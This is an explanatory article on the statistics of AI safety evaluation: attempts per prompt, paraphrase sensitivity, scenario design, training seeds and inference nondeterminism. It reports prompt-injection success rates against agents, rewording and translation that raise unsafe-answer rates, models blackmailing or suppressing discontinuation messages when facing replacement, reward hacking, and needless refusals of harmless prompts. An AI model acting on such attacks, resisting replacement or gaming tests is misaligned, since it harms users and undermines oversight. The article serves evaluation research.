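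This would cut the number of attempts per combination from 159,000 to 15,900. Using fewer requests also worked reasonably well. The average error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

The average makes the method look slightly better than it is, because five of the 12 true rates were above 98%, which left little room for error. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, the worst by six percentage points, so a tester who needs a cautious figure should add a margin to the forecast.

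The method also assumes a Beta distribution, under which every prompt has some chance of failing. In the example above, the forecast for a million attempts would be 97.5%. If a tenth of the prompts could never produce an unsafe answer, the true figure could not exceed 90%. Feng and colleagues checked forecasts up to 1,000 attempts, so a forecast for a million would depend mainly on the assumed distribution.

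In this experiment, the wording of the request, the model's answer and the judge's label could all vary between attempts. The forecasts therefore describe persistent attackers, who are likely to do better than someone who just regenerates the answer to a fixed prompt. Each forecast also applies to only one attack. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the 15th.

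### Results by number of attempts in system cards

A system card reports the tests a developer ran on a new model. Some of Anthropic's cards give results for different numbers of attempts, mostly in tests of prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow it.

The card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The figures are the probability that an attacker finds at least one attack that works:

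| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another developer, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't exact, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with some of Anthropic's safeguards on and, as Anthropic understands it, tested the others through their public services, which may have had different protections.

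The low figures for Fable 5.1 come from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the true rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. The 1.0% success rate after 15 attempts is also an average across different uses of the agent. Attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other software tools.

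Earlier system cards covered more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. A forecast based only on the single-attempt rate would therefore have overstated the risk at 100 attempts by 36 percentage points. This gap suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

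Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attack had the same 17.8% chance of success on each attempt, the figure would have passed 98% after 20 attempts. Safeguards lowered the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

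According to VentureBeat, Anthropic is the only AI developer that publishes such numbers. Readers who want to compare the risk from persistent attackers across companies therefore have to rely mainly on outside tests such as Gray Swan's, which also covered models from Google and OpenAI.

The card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports two success rates for professional attackers, who made ten attempts against browser agents in each of 129 web environments. As VentureBeat explains, one is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the other is the share of environments where at least one did. If attackers succeeded exactly once in each of 40 environments, the first rate would be 3.1% and the second 31%. If they succeeded on every attempt in those 40, both would be 31%. Reporting both rates lets readers distinguish these cases.

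Other parts of the cards give only the average. Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests ten times each in its coding tool on Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. The model refused 90.3% of the time, so about 59 of the 610 runs did not end in a refusal. Those runs could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59, so the any-failure rate at 10 could be anywhere from 10% to 97%. Anthropic could narrow this range using the runs it already has.

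### How many tries should a test allow?

The any-failure rate suits cases where the first failure does most of the harm and someone can keep trying until it happens. A user who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one complete set, even if it comes after 99 refusals. One failure is also enough when an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records. When harms add up, as with mildly misleading answers, the average rate is more useful, because multiplying it by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures.

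An attacker can get many tries without prompting the same system repeatedly. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has an independent 0.1% chance of following the hidden instruction, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. None of the recipients would see an unusual number of attempts.

A large k, the number of attempts, can overstate what real attackers achieve. Some of Anthropic's other tests allow many attempts per scenario and let attackers refine their methods against the test. The company calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and are more likely to be detected if they keep trying. If a provider reliably suspends accounts after five suspicious requests, the any-failure rate at 5 is a better guide to the risk from one account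 than the rate at 200, though an attacker with 40 accounts would still get 200 tries.

Retries within one conversation are not independent, because the earlier refusal stays in the model's context and may make another refusal more or less likely. A test that starts a new conversation for every try measures the risk from users who do the same, but it may understate or overstate the failure rate for users who argue with the model.

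For ordinary use, a failure rate measured over k tries overstates the risk if k is higher than the number of times people ask. A provider with usage records can weight the risk at each number of tries by the share of users who ask that many times. Suppose a prompt fails 1% of the time, 95% of users ask it once and 5% ask it 20 times. The share who see at least one unsafe answer is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 18.2%, or about 1.9%. The users who ask 20 times account for almost half of that total.

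## How much does rewording the prompt move the rate?

People often reword a request when they ask a chatbot again, and each wording has its own failure probability. A test that uses one fixed wording measures only one of these probabilities. In an example from *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request from a standard benchmark but did not consistently refuse variations on it.

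In the earlier example, half of all wordings of a request never produced an unsafe answer. Suppose the other half produce one 20% of the time instead of 10%. The average failure rate is 10%, and the standard deviation between wordings is also 10 points. A tester who picks one wording and samples 1,000 answers will measure about 0% or about 20%, and almost never anything close to 10%. With B = 0.01 and W = 0.08, the earlier formula for grouped runs gives these standard errors:

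| Wordings | Answers per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 points |
| 25 | 40 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |

Most tests contain hundreds of different requests, which reduces the error from wording. If wording affects each request independently, wordings that raise the failure rate partly cancel those that lower it. With 300 requests in one wording each, a 10-point spread between wordings adds only about 10/√300, or 0.6 points, to the error in the overall rate. But the errors don't cancel if all the requests share a style, such as blunt one-sentence commands, and that style changes the rate.

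### Writing paraphrases and checking them

The easiest way to get paraphrases is to ask a language model, but many models refuse to rewrite harmful requests. Angell and colleagues chose Grok-3, a model from xAI, because it refused less often than comparable models. They told it they were safety researchers and asked for 25 paraphrases of each request. It still refused four of the 313 requests, all related to biosecurity, so the experiment may have left out some of the most dangerous requests.

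Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, reworded each request in four ways. For the first, they used machine translation software, which doesn't refuse requests, to translate the text into a language unlike English, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back again. They looked for results that overlapped with the original enough to be the same request but not enough to be a near copy. The second version was a Chinese translation, and the third put Chinese phrases into the English sentence. For the fourth, a language model turned the request into an indirect or hypothetical question.

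Overlapping text doesn't guarantee the same meaning, so Zhou and colleagues also had a judge model check whether each version kept the original intent. It approved 92% to 94% of the versions made by translation, but only 82% of the indirect questions, some of which had softened the request by making it abstract. A model that answers a softened request with harmless generalities will look safer than it is.

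Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, used a stricter filter for their test, ProtectionBench. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 prompts once and had to keep every object, number and option without adding hazards or moral rules. Two other models then separately checked whether the meaning was the same, the constraints were intact, the English was natural and the wording had really changed. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either model failed on any point, which left 262. They also read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no changes in meaning.

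Angell and colleagues report no such filter. They describe Grok-3's paraphrases as generally equivalent to the originals, and most of their published examples are close. But one leaves out the second of two questions, and another drops the user's admission that they want to trick a shop. A model may answer a request without that kind of admission because it sounds more innocent.

### Twenty-five rewrites of each request

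Angell and colleagues estimated the failure probability of every rewrite with importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights them back to their true frequency. They found that ordinary rewrites, with no attempt to get around safety training, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. The table gives their results for two requests about prejudice:

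| Model | First request, original | Worst of 25 rewrites | Second request, original | Worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 0.15% | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% | 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The smallest figures are rough estimates. Nobody can check a probability of 1 in 200 billion by ordinary sampling, and an estimate from a few hundred answers can be far too low if those answers miss the most likely route to a harmful answer. But a rise from almost never to 19% or 28% is large whatever the exact starting rate.

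An ordinary test would miss many of these shifts. Llama-3.1-8B's failure probability on the first request rose about 10,000-fold, yet there is an 87% chance that 100 sampled answers to the riskier wording would all be safe. A single greedy answer would provide even less information.

The failure rate of the worst of 25 wordings doesn't show how a typical wording performs, because that wording was picked for having the highest rate. Suppose the failure probability has a median of 0.01% across wordings, and its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to a factor of ten. The worst of 25 random wordings will then typically fail about 0.8% of the time, or 80 times the median. The average over all wordings is 0.14%, because a few risky wordings cause most of the failures. Seven in eight wordings fall below that average, so a test with one wording will usually underestimate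 the average failure rate.

Choosing the highest of 25 estimates tends to select one that is too high by chance. To check for this, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 new answers to the original and 100 to the worst rewrite for each of 100 requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The selected rewrites really were riskier than the originals, although a set of 25 random rewrites would nearly always include at least one riskier than the original.

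### A paraphrase check that found no reliable shift

Each prompt in ProtectionBench describes a person or animal in little danger and an object about to be damaged, such as a dog standing in shallow water near an e-book reader. The model has to say which it would deal with first, and the test counts how often it picks the person or animal. Many people would not call either choice a safety failure, and Li and colleagues don't treat either as morally wrong, but they estimate the rate in the same way as a failure rate.

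They collected four answers to each of the 262 accepted rewrites from each of four models, and compared them with answers to the originals:

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

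All four intervals include zero, so the experiment found no statistically reliable shift, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable one. GLM 5.3 Flash's rate could have risen by nine points, about half its original value, and the interval for Jev 1.13 is 32 points wide. The intervals are wide partly because the prompts come from only 34 basic situations, which Li and colleagues correctly treat as the independent groups.

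### Why the two results differ

Angell and colleagues picked out the worst rewrite of each request, whereas Li and colleagues compared averages over hundreds of prompts with one rewrite each. As with temperature, opposite effects on different prompts can cancel in the average.

Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment. They gave 370 harmful requests to five models at temperature 0, in the original wording and the four other forms. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers, with the average calculated from the rates for each form:

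| Model | Original | Average of five forms | Lowest and highest form | Unsafe in at least one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 7.3–13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 4.3–7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 10.8–15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 6.5–14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 6.8–20.0% | 25.1% |

The failure rate differed significantly from the rate with the original wording in only six of the 20 comparisons, and most of those differences were decreases. The only significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini with requests in Chinese. But the wording did affect which requests failed. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of all requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in another.

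Zhou and colleagues checked whether repetition alone caused the extra failures by sending the original requests five times to two of the models at temperature 0. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in text. The extra failures in those two models therefore came from the new wordings.

The rarity of the behavior partly explains the contrast between Angell and colleagues' results and ProtectionBench. A probability of 1 in 7 million can rise 10,000-fold, but a rate of 15% can't rise sevenfold without exceeding 100%. Rarity can't explain the whole contrast, because if rewording had multiplied the odds by ten on every ProtectionBench prompt, a rate of 15% would have become 64%, and the test would easily have detected it. The rewrites must have had smaller effects, or effects that largely cancelled each other out.

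Strict filtering probably explains some of the difference too, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that its effect is small. When they counted only the versions that kept the original intent, the share of requests with at least one version that got an unsafe answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. The share did not change for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. Another possible explanation is that particular alarming words affect refusals but not a choice between a dog and an e-book reader. None of these experiments tested this.

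Rewording can also cause needless refusals. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with 250 harmless prompts and found that between 6% and 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) studied this inconsistency with 10,000 prompts in groups of paraphrases, and concluded that the overall rate of mistaken refusals can hide contradictory decisions about nearly identical requests.

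### Changing the scenario in tests of agents

Tests for deception or sabotage usually put a model in a fictional workplace, with instructions, emails and documents. In Anthropic's experiments on agentic misalignment, for example, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. These scenarios give a tester much more to vary than the phrasing of one request.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used 11 scenarios, three of them adapted from Anthropic's. Each gives the model a chance to do something its operators would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. The researchers independently varied 12 features, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with the company's, and whether the instructions encouraged the model to consult people.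 They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models at temperature 1.

According to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, a stated goal and a goal conflict each multiplied the odds of such behavior by about 1.5. Either one would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. Instructions to avoid misaligned actions or to consult people also had large effects. Renaming the tag that marked the model's reasoning made very little difference.

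Effects in individual scenarios can be much larger than these averages. In one scenario, the user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of runs. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, and the researchers included a conflict in 75% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate with a conflict must therefore have been about 71%. If only half the runs had included a conflict, the reported rate would have been about 35%, and without any conflicts it would have been close to zero. The failures were also not clearly misaligned, since the models often asked the user for clarification first.

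The mix of scenarios matters just as much. GPT-5 took disapproved actions in only one of the 11 scenarios, where it did so in 30% of runs. That scenario supplied almost a third of GPT-5's runs, so the model's overall rate was 9%. If each scenario had equal weight, the rate would be 2.7%. Järviniemi and colleagues add that some of these failures may reflect confusion about the task.

These rates probably overstate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers modified the scenarios until failures appeared. The first versions typically produced no failures, and some scenarios needed about a dozen changes.

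Such tuning can also distort comparisons. Suppose a tester adjusts a scenario with a threat to the AI until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees the rate fall. The rate may have fallen even if the threat itself had no effect, since almost any change would move the scenario away from the exact version that happened to work. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their modifications on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. They also gave more weight to how each feature changed the rate than to the rates themselves.

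Automated auditing tools write a new scenario for every run. In Petri, one of the best known, an auditor model receives a short instruction and then plays the user and simulates the surroundings, while a judge model scores the result. Bloom, a related tool, is meant to measure how often a behavior occurs. Writing new scenarios makes the test less dependent on one fixed prompt, but the scenarios depend on the auditor and its instructions. As a precaution, the 2026 study *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* supplements 12 of Petri's instructions with 12 rephrased versions.

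Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how much the material given to the auditor can change the score. They used Petri to test for reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks, with about 20 runs per combination of models and material. When Grok 4.5 audited a copy of itself, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a 1-to-10 scale. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, giving it records of Grok 4.5's behavior on a related benchmark raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1.

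Much of the increase also appeared when the auditor saw only a summary of the benchmark. When Slater and colleagues changed the description of reward hacking, the records no longer had an effect. These results are average severity scores, not failure rates, but two testers using the same tool on the same model could still reach different conclusions.

### Average, range or worst wording

Risk per use is the average failure rate across wordings, weighted by how often people use each one. A single standard wording can give a rate above or below that average. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the original wording gave a lower rate than the average of the five forms for the two GPT models and a higher rate for the other three. The five-form average is only a rough guide to risk per use, because it gives a mixture of English and Chinese the same weight as plain English.

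The failure rate under the worst wording overstates the risk per use, sometimes greatly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of harmful requests in their original wording and 91.5% when they were reworded in the most effective of several styles. The higher rate applies only to people who write in that style.

The average failure rate for one attempt greatly understates the risk when a user keeps trying. In the example with failure rates of 0% and 20%, a user who picks one wording at random and tries it ten times has a 45% chance of getting an unsafe answer. Choosing a wording at random for each try raises the chance to 65%, and an attacker who already knows the 20% wording has an 89% chance in ten tries.

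Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to at most 14.9% of requests in any single form, but 27.8% of requests got an unsafe answer in at least one form. The second figure is a better guide to what a persistent user could find by trying several forms. It can rise but not fall as testers add forms, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many they tried.

A forecast of failures across a deployment has to account for rare wordings with high failure rates. In the bell-curve example, a million queries would produce about 1,400 failures. A tester who used the median wording would predict 100, and one who used the worst of 25 wordings would predict about 8,000.

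The range from the safest to the riskiest wording shows how sensitive a model is, but it doesn't estimate any of these risks. It tends to widen as the tester tries more wordings, and chance alone can make it look wide. If 20 wordings all have a true failure rate of 5% and the tester samples 20 answers to each, the highest measured rate will be at least 15% about four times in five. Sampling the riskiest wording again, as Angell and colleagues did, gives a fairer estimate of its rate.

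Zhou and colleagues calculated that testing with one of their five forms would find, on average, 53% of the requests that failed in at least one form. Testing with three would find 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of forms, in which three of the four new ones relied on the same translation software, and a sixth form could expose failures that all five missed.

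## How much depends on the seed, and does fixing it help?

A tester who reports results "over five seeds" could mean five separately trained agents, five sets of episodes with one agent, or five answers to each prompt. These support different claims:

| Seed | What a new value produces | What an average over many values describes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A different agent | The training method |
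| Environment | A different episode | One agent, over a range of episodes |
| Sampling | A different answer | One model, on a fixed set of prompts |

More seeds of one kind can't make up for having too few of another. In the earlier formula for grouped runs, each trained agent is one group, so even 10,000 episodes with one agent count as only one observation of the training method.

### How far apart are agents from the same method?

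Researchers have known for years that the training seed affects results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm with identical settings on ten seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' averages looked like results from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argued that scores from a handful of runs should be reported with confidence intervals.

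In *CRAX*, a benchmark for agents that train under safety limits, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks. On average, the 95% confidence interval extended above and below the mean by about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. These figures combine reward with safety cost, a running total of penalties for events such as touching a hazard.

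The benchmark counts an agent as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. Suppose a method has a mean cost of 20. With three seeds and a 40% margin, the true mean could be as high as 28, so the tester can't say whether the method meets the limit. With five seeds and a 22% margin, the upper end is 24.4, just under the limit.

Much of the early narrowing probably comes from the formula for the interval. The usual 95% interval is the standard error times a multiplier, which is large for small samples because the tester also has to estimate the spread from the same few results. The multiplier drops from 12.7 for two seeds to 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five, while the standard error falls by only 37% from two seeds to five.

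The averages also combine tasks with very different margins. With ten seeds, the margin was about 5% on the two easiest tasks but around 30% on three others, where training occasionally produced an agent that had learned nothing useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three agents happened to be alike, which a tester who stopped at three could not have known.

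### An accidental repetition

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested a way of training simulated cars that adds a bonus when an image model rates the scene as safe. They used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and called an episode a catastrophe if its safety cost exceeded 100, four times the agent's budget. They also trained a second set of agents to test a refinement, but the refinement was never switched on. The second set was therefore an independent repetition of the first:

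| Setting | First set | Second set | Difference in points | p-value | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3 agents) | 25.2% (5 agents) | −7.5 | 0.54 | 8–50% |
| Medium | 28.0% (5 agents) | 21.2% (5 agents) | −6.8 | 0.43 | 6–44% |
| Hard | 19.4% (10 agents) | 27.6% (5 agents) | +8.2 | 0.29 | 0–48% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, as expected when the method is the same. Their size shows how much two valid measurements of one method can differ. In the Hard setting, the standard deviation across agents was 13.1 points, so a gap of about seven points between a group of ten agents and a group of five is typical.

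In the main result, the bonus cut catastrophes in the Hard setting from 31.6% to 19.4%, a fall of 12.2 points (95% interval 3.2 to 21.8). If Tetteh and Fleming had trained only the second set, the fall would have been 4.0 points. Pooling both sets gives 9.5. They treat the direction of the effect as detectable but its size as imprecise, which seems right.

Whether the bonus appeared to reduce catastrophes depended on the seed. With seed 456, the catastrophe rate was 60% without the bonus and 18% with it. With seed 789, it was 14% without the bonus and 40% with it.

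Part of the average improvement may also come from cars that hardly moved. With the bonus, 28.6% of Hard episodes had no safety cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. Two of the ten agents produced most of those episodes.

### The unsafe agent behind a good average

An average over training seeds can describe none of the agents that went into it. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents with each of eight methods and tested every agent on 1,000 episodes. In one task, a simulated quadrotor had to fly a loop without crossing a ceiling. In the other, a simple vehicle had to stay in its lane. They report safety rates, including the lowest for any of the ten agents. As failure rates, some of their results are:

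| Task | Method | All episodes | Interquartile mean over agents | Worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | CPO | 30.0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | SAC-Lagrangian | 41.4% | 35.7% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | SAC, high penalty | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Lane-keeping | CPO | 35.8% | 26.3% | 100% |
| Lane-keeping | MPS | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.2% |

CPO and SAC-Lagrangian train a policy to keep its average safety cost within a limit. High-penalty SAC subtracts a large amount from the reward for each violation, and MPS switches to a recovery program when an action looks unsafe.

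The quadrotor figures for CPO are consistent with seven agents that never failed and three that always did. The failure rate over all episodes would then be 30%, although each agent's own rate would be either 0% or 100%.

The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommended, leaves out roughly the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes it less sensitive to outliers, which is useful for comparing scores, but in safety evaluations it can discard the agents that matter most. With seven perfect agents and three that always fail, dropping two from each end leaves five perfect agents and one that fails, for a failure rate of 16.7%, as in the table.

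The right number depends on whether the developer tests each agent before deploying it. If a developer trains one agent and deploys it untested, the risk is 30%. If the developer tests each agent first, even a few episodes will expose one that always fails, so the average overstates the risk from the agents that pass. The average understates the risk to anyone who receives one of the three failing agents.

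The worst result also depends on how many agents the researcher trains. If one training run in ten produces an unsafe agent, three seeds will produce at least one 27% of the time, ten seeds will do so 65% of the time, and a 95% chance takes 29 seeds. Finding that all ten agents are safe is still compatible with up to 26% of training runs producing unsafe ones, however many episodes each agent completes.

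Yun and colleagues' own method had no failures with any of the ten seeds. Its final layer replaces any action that would rule out a safe recovery, and they prove that this works for any seed, whatever the training produces, provided that their equations describe the vehicle correctly. When they removed the layer from one trained quadrotor agent, the agent crossed the ceiling in every episode.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

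During training, developers save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, and often keep the one that does best in a short test. On average, its score in that test overstates how well it performs, because it was chosen partly for getting lucky episodes.

Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints that all have the same true failure rate, and tests each on ten fresh episodes:

| True failure rate | Chance that a given checkpoint shows no failures | Chance that at least one of 20 shows none |
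|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 11% | 90% |
| 30% | 3% | 44% |

A developer who reports the winner's score will almost always report 0% for an agent that actually fails 10% of the time. Testing the winner again on 1,000 new episodes removes the bias and gives a result close to 10%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. If the retest includes the ten episodes used to choose the winner, some of the bias remains.

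Yun and colleagues followed this procedure, choosing one checkpoint from each training run using ten episodes, then running it for 1,000 episodes and reporting only the result from those 1,000 episodes. Tetteh and Fleming avoided the problem in their main comparison by testing the final checkpoint of every run.

Choosing the best of several seeds creates a separate problem that retesting doesn't solve, because the chosen agent's result overstates how well the method typically performs. For one follow-up experiment, Yun and colleagues used the quadrotor agent that had tracked its path best out of ten. Its average position error was 0.50 metres, against a mean of 0.61 for all ten agents. With 1,000 episodes per agent, that gap is probably a real difference in skill. The 0.50 is a fair measure of that agent, but someone who trains a single new agent should expect about 0.61.

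### How many seeds does a comparison need?

Let σ be the standard deviation of the failure rate between agents, and δ the true difference between two methods. With n agents per method, the standard error of the measured difference is σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the 80%. Solving for n gives

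n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

With the spread in the Hard setting, about 13 points, the requirements are:

| True difference | Agents per method |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 7 |
| 10 points | 27 |
| 5 points | 107 |
| 2 points | 664 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for small groups, so the first row should be eight. Halving the difference quadruples the number of agents.

By this calculation, a comparison with ten agents per method can reliably detect only differences of 16 points or more. If the true effect of the image bonus was 12.2 points, the experiment had a 55% chance of detecting it. Significant results from a study this small also tend to overstate the true difference, because a difference has to exceed about 11 points to be significant. If the true difference is six points, any significant result in the right direction will be nearly double that or more.

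With three agents per method, some tests can't find a statistically significant difference, however large the gap is. An exact permutation test calculates how often a random division of the six agents into two groups of three would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. There are only 20 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, or 0.10 if the test counts differences in either direction.

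Running each agent for longer helps less than training more agents. At a catastrophe rate of about 22%, chance variation over 50 episodes has a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, compared with a total of 13. Because variances add, removing this variation completely would still leave a standard deviation of 11.7 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would then take 22 agents per method instead of 27.

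Computing time often limits how many seeds a study can run. Tetteh and Fleming took about 10.5 hours to train one pair of agents for the Hard setting, one with the bonus and one without. A comparison that could detect a five-point difference would need 107 pairs, or 47 days on one graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues' simulator can complete a training run on one of its simpler tasks in 13 minutes, so the same number of runs (214) would take about two days.

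### Simulators that do not repeat themselves

A fixed environment seed should reproduce an episode exactly, but Tetteh and Fleming found several ways this can fail. In MetaDrive, a seed fixed the map, but by default the simulator could draw new traffic at every reset, so the same seed could produce different vehicles on the same road. When they reused a simulator for several episodes, it also kept some of its state, so each episode depended on the ones before it.

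Fixing the traffic and starting a new simulator for each episode solved both problems. Five repeated episodes then had identical rewards, costs and lengths. Bullet Safety-Gym, another simulator in the study, had no working seed, so requesting the same seed twice gave different starting positions.

In an earlier evaluation with random traffic and a shared simulator, the image bonus appeared to cut the catastrophe rate in the Medium setting from 41% to 26%, and made almost no difference in the Hard setting. Under the final protocol, there was an improvement in Hard but not in Medium. The two evaluations also used different agents and numbers of episodes, so the simulator may not be the main cause of the change.

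A fixed seed can also select the same wrong episode every time. Tetteh and Fleming requested seeds 10,000 to 10,049 for testing. The software divided each number by 10,000, the size of the training pool, and used the remainder, so these became scenarios 0 to 49 of the pool. A tester who assumed that these seeds produced new roads would have reported the results as performance on unfamiliar roads, although the agent might already have trained on them.

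Fixing the training seed doesn't guarantee the same agent either. Four agents in the second Hard set had the same seed numbers and settings as four in the first, but their average catastrophe rate was 34.5%, compared with 23.0% for the originals. In a racing simulator, Tetteh and Fleming repeated five training runs with identical settings. In four of the five, the original and the repeat differed more than twofold in safety cost at some point.

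### Why temperature 0 still gives varying text

Even at temperature 0, where a new seed should make no difference, Larsen found byte-identical answers for only 73.4% of prompts with one language model and 17.6% with another.

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up millions of rounded numbers for every token.

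In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one graphics processor, and every result matched to the last bit. This is evidence against the common assumption that the order varies because the processor does thousands of calculations at once and they finish unpredictably.

The main cause was the changing load from other users. A server processes requests in batches to save time, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that batch size varies unpredictably because server load does. This also happens on other types of processor.

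Chugh recounts in a blog post that Thinking Machines also measured the effect on text, and found 80 different texts among 1,000 answers from a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0. The most common text appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A tiny rounding difference can change which token is chosen only when two are almost tied, but once it does, everything after that token can change too.

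Longer answers have more chances for a tie. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing, a 50-token refusal will come out identical 95% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time. A model that refuses briefly will therefore look more repeatable than one that writes long answers, which may explain part of the gap between Larsen's models.

Answers can differ in text and still get the same safety label. The first few words of an answer often determine whether it is a refusal, before rounding has had much chance to affect the text. That fits the earlier finding that almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in text but none changed from safe to unsafe. Rounding may have more effect on models that reason at length before answering, because a small change early in the reasoning can affect whether the model refuses.

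Software can remove the variation by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *The Unseen Variable* reports that all 1,000 answers in the Thinking Machines experiment were identical with this change. However, the change makes the software slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of about 34% for its version, compared with 61.5% for the original.

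The LMSYS version also works when the model samples its answers. A tester can therefore run a model at temperature 1, as customers do, and still reproduce every answer from its seed. This removes much of the reason for testers who run the model themselves to use greedy decoding for repeatability. With a 34% overhead, the same computing budget produces about a quarter fewer answers, which raises the standard error by 16%.

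### What a fixed seed leaves out

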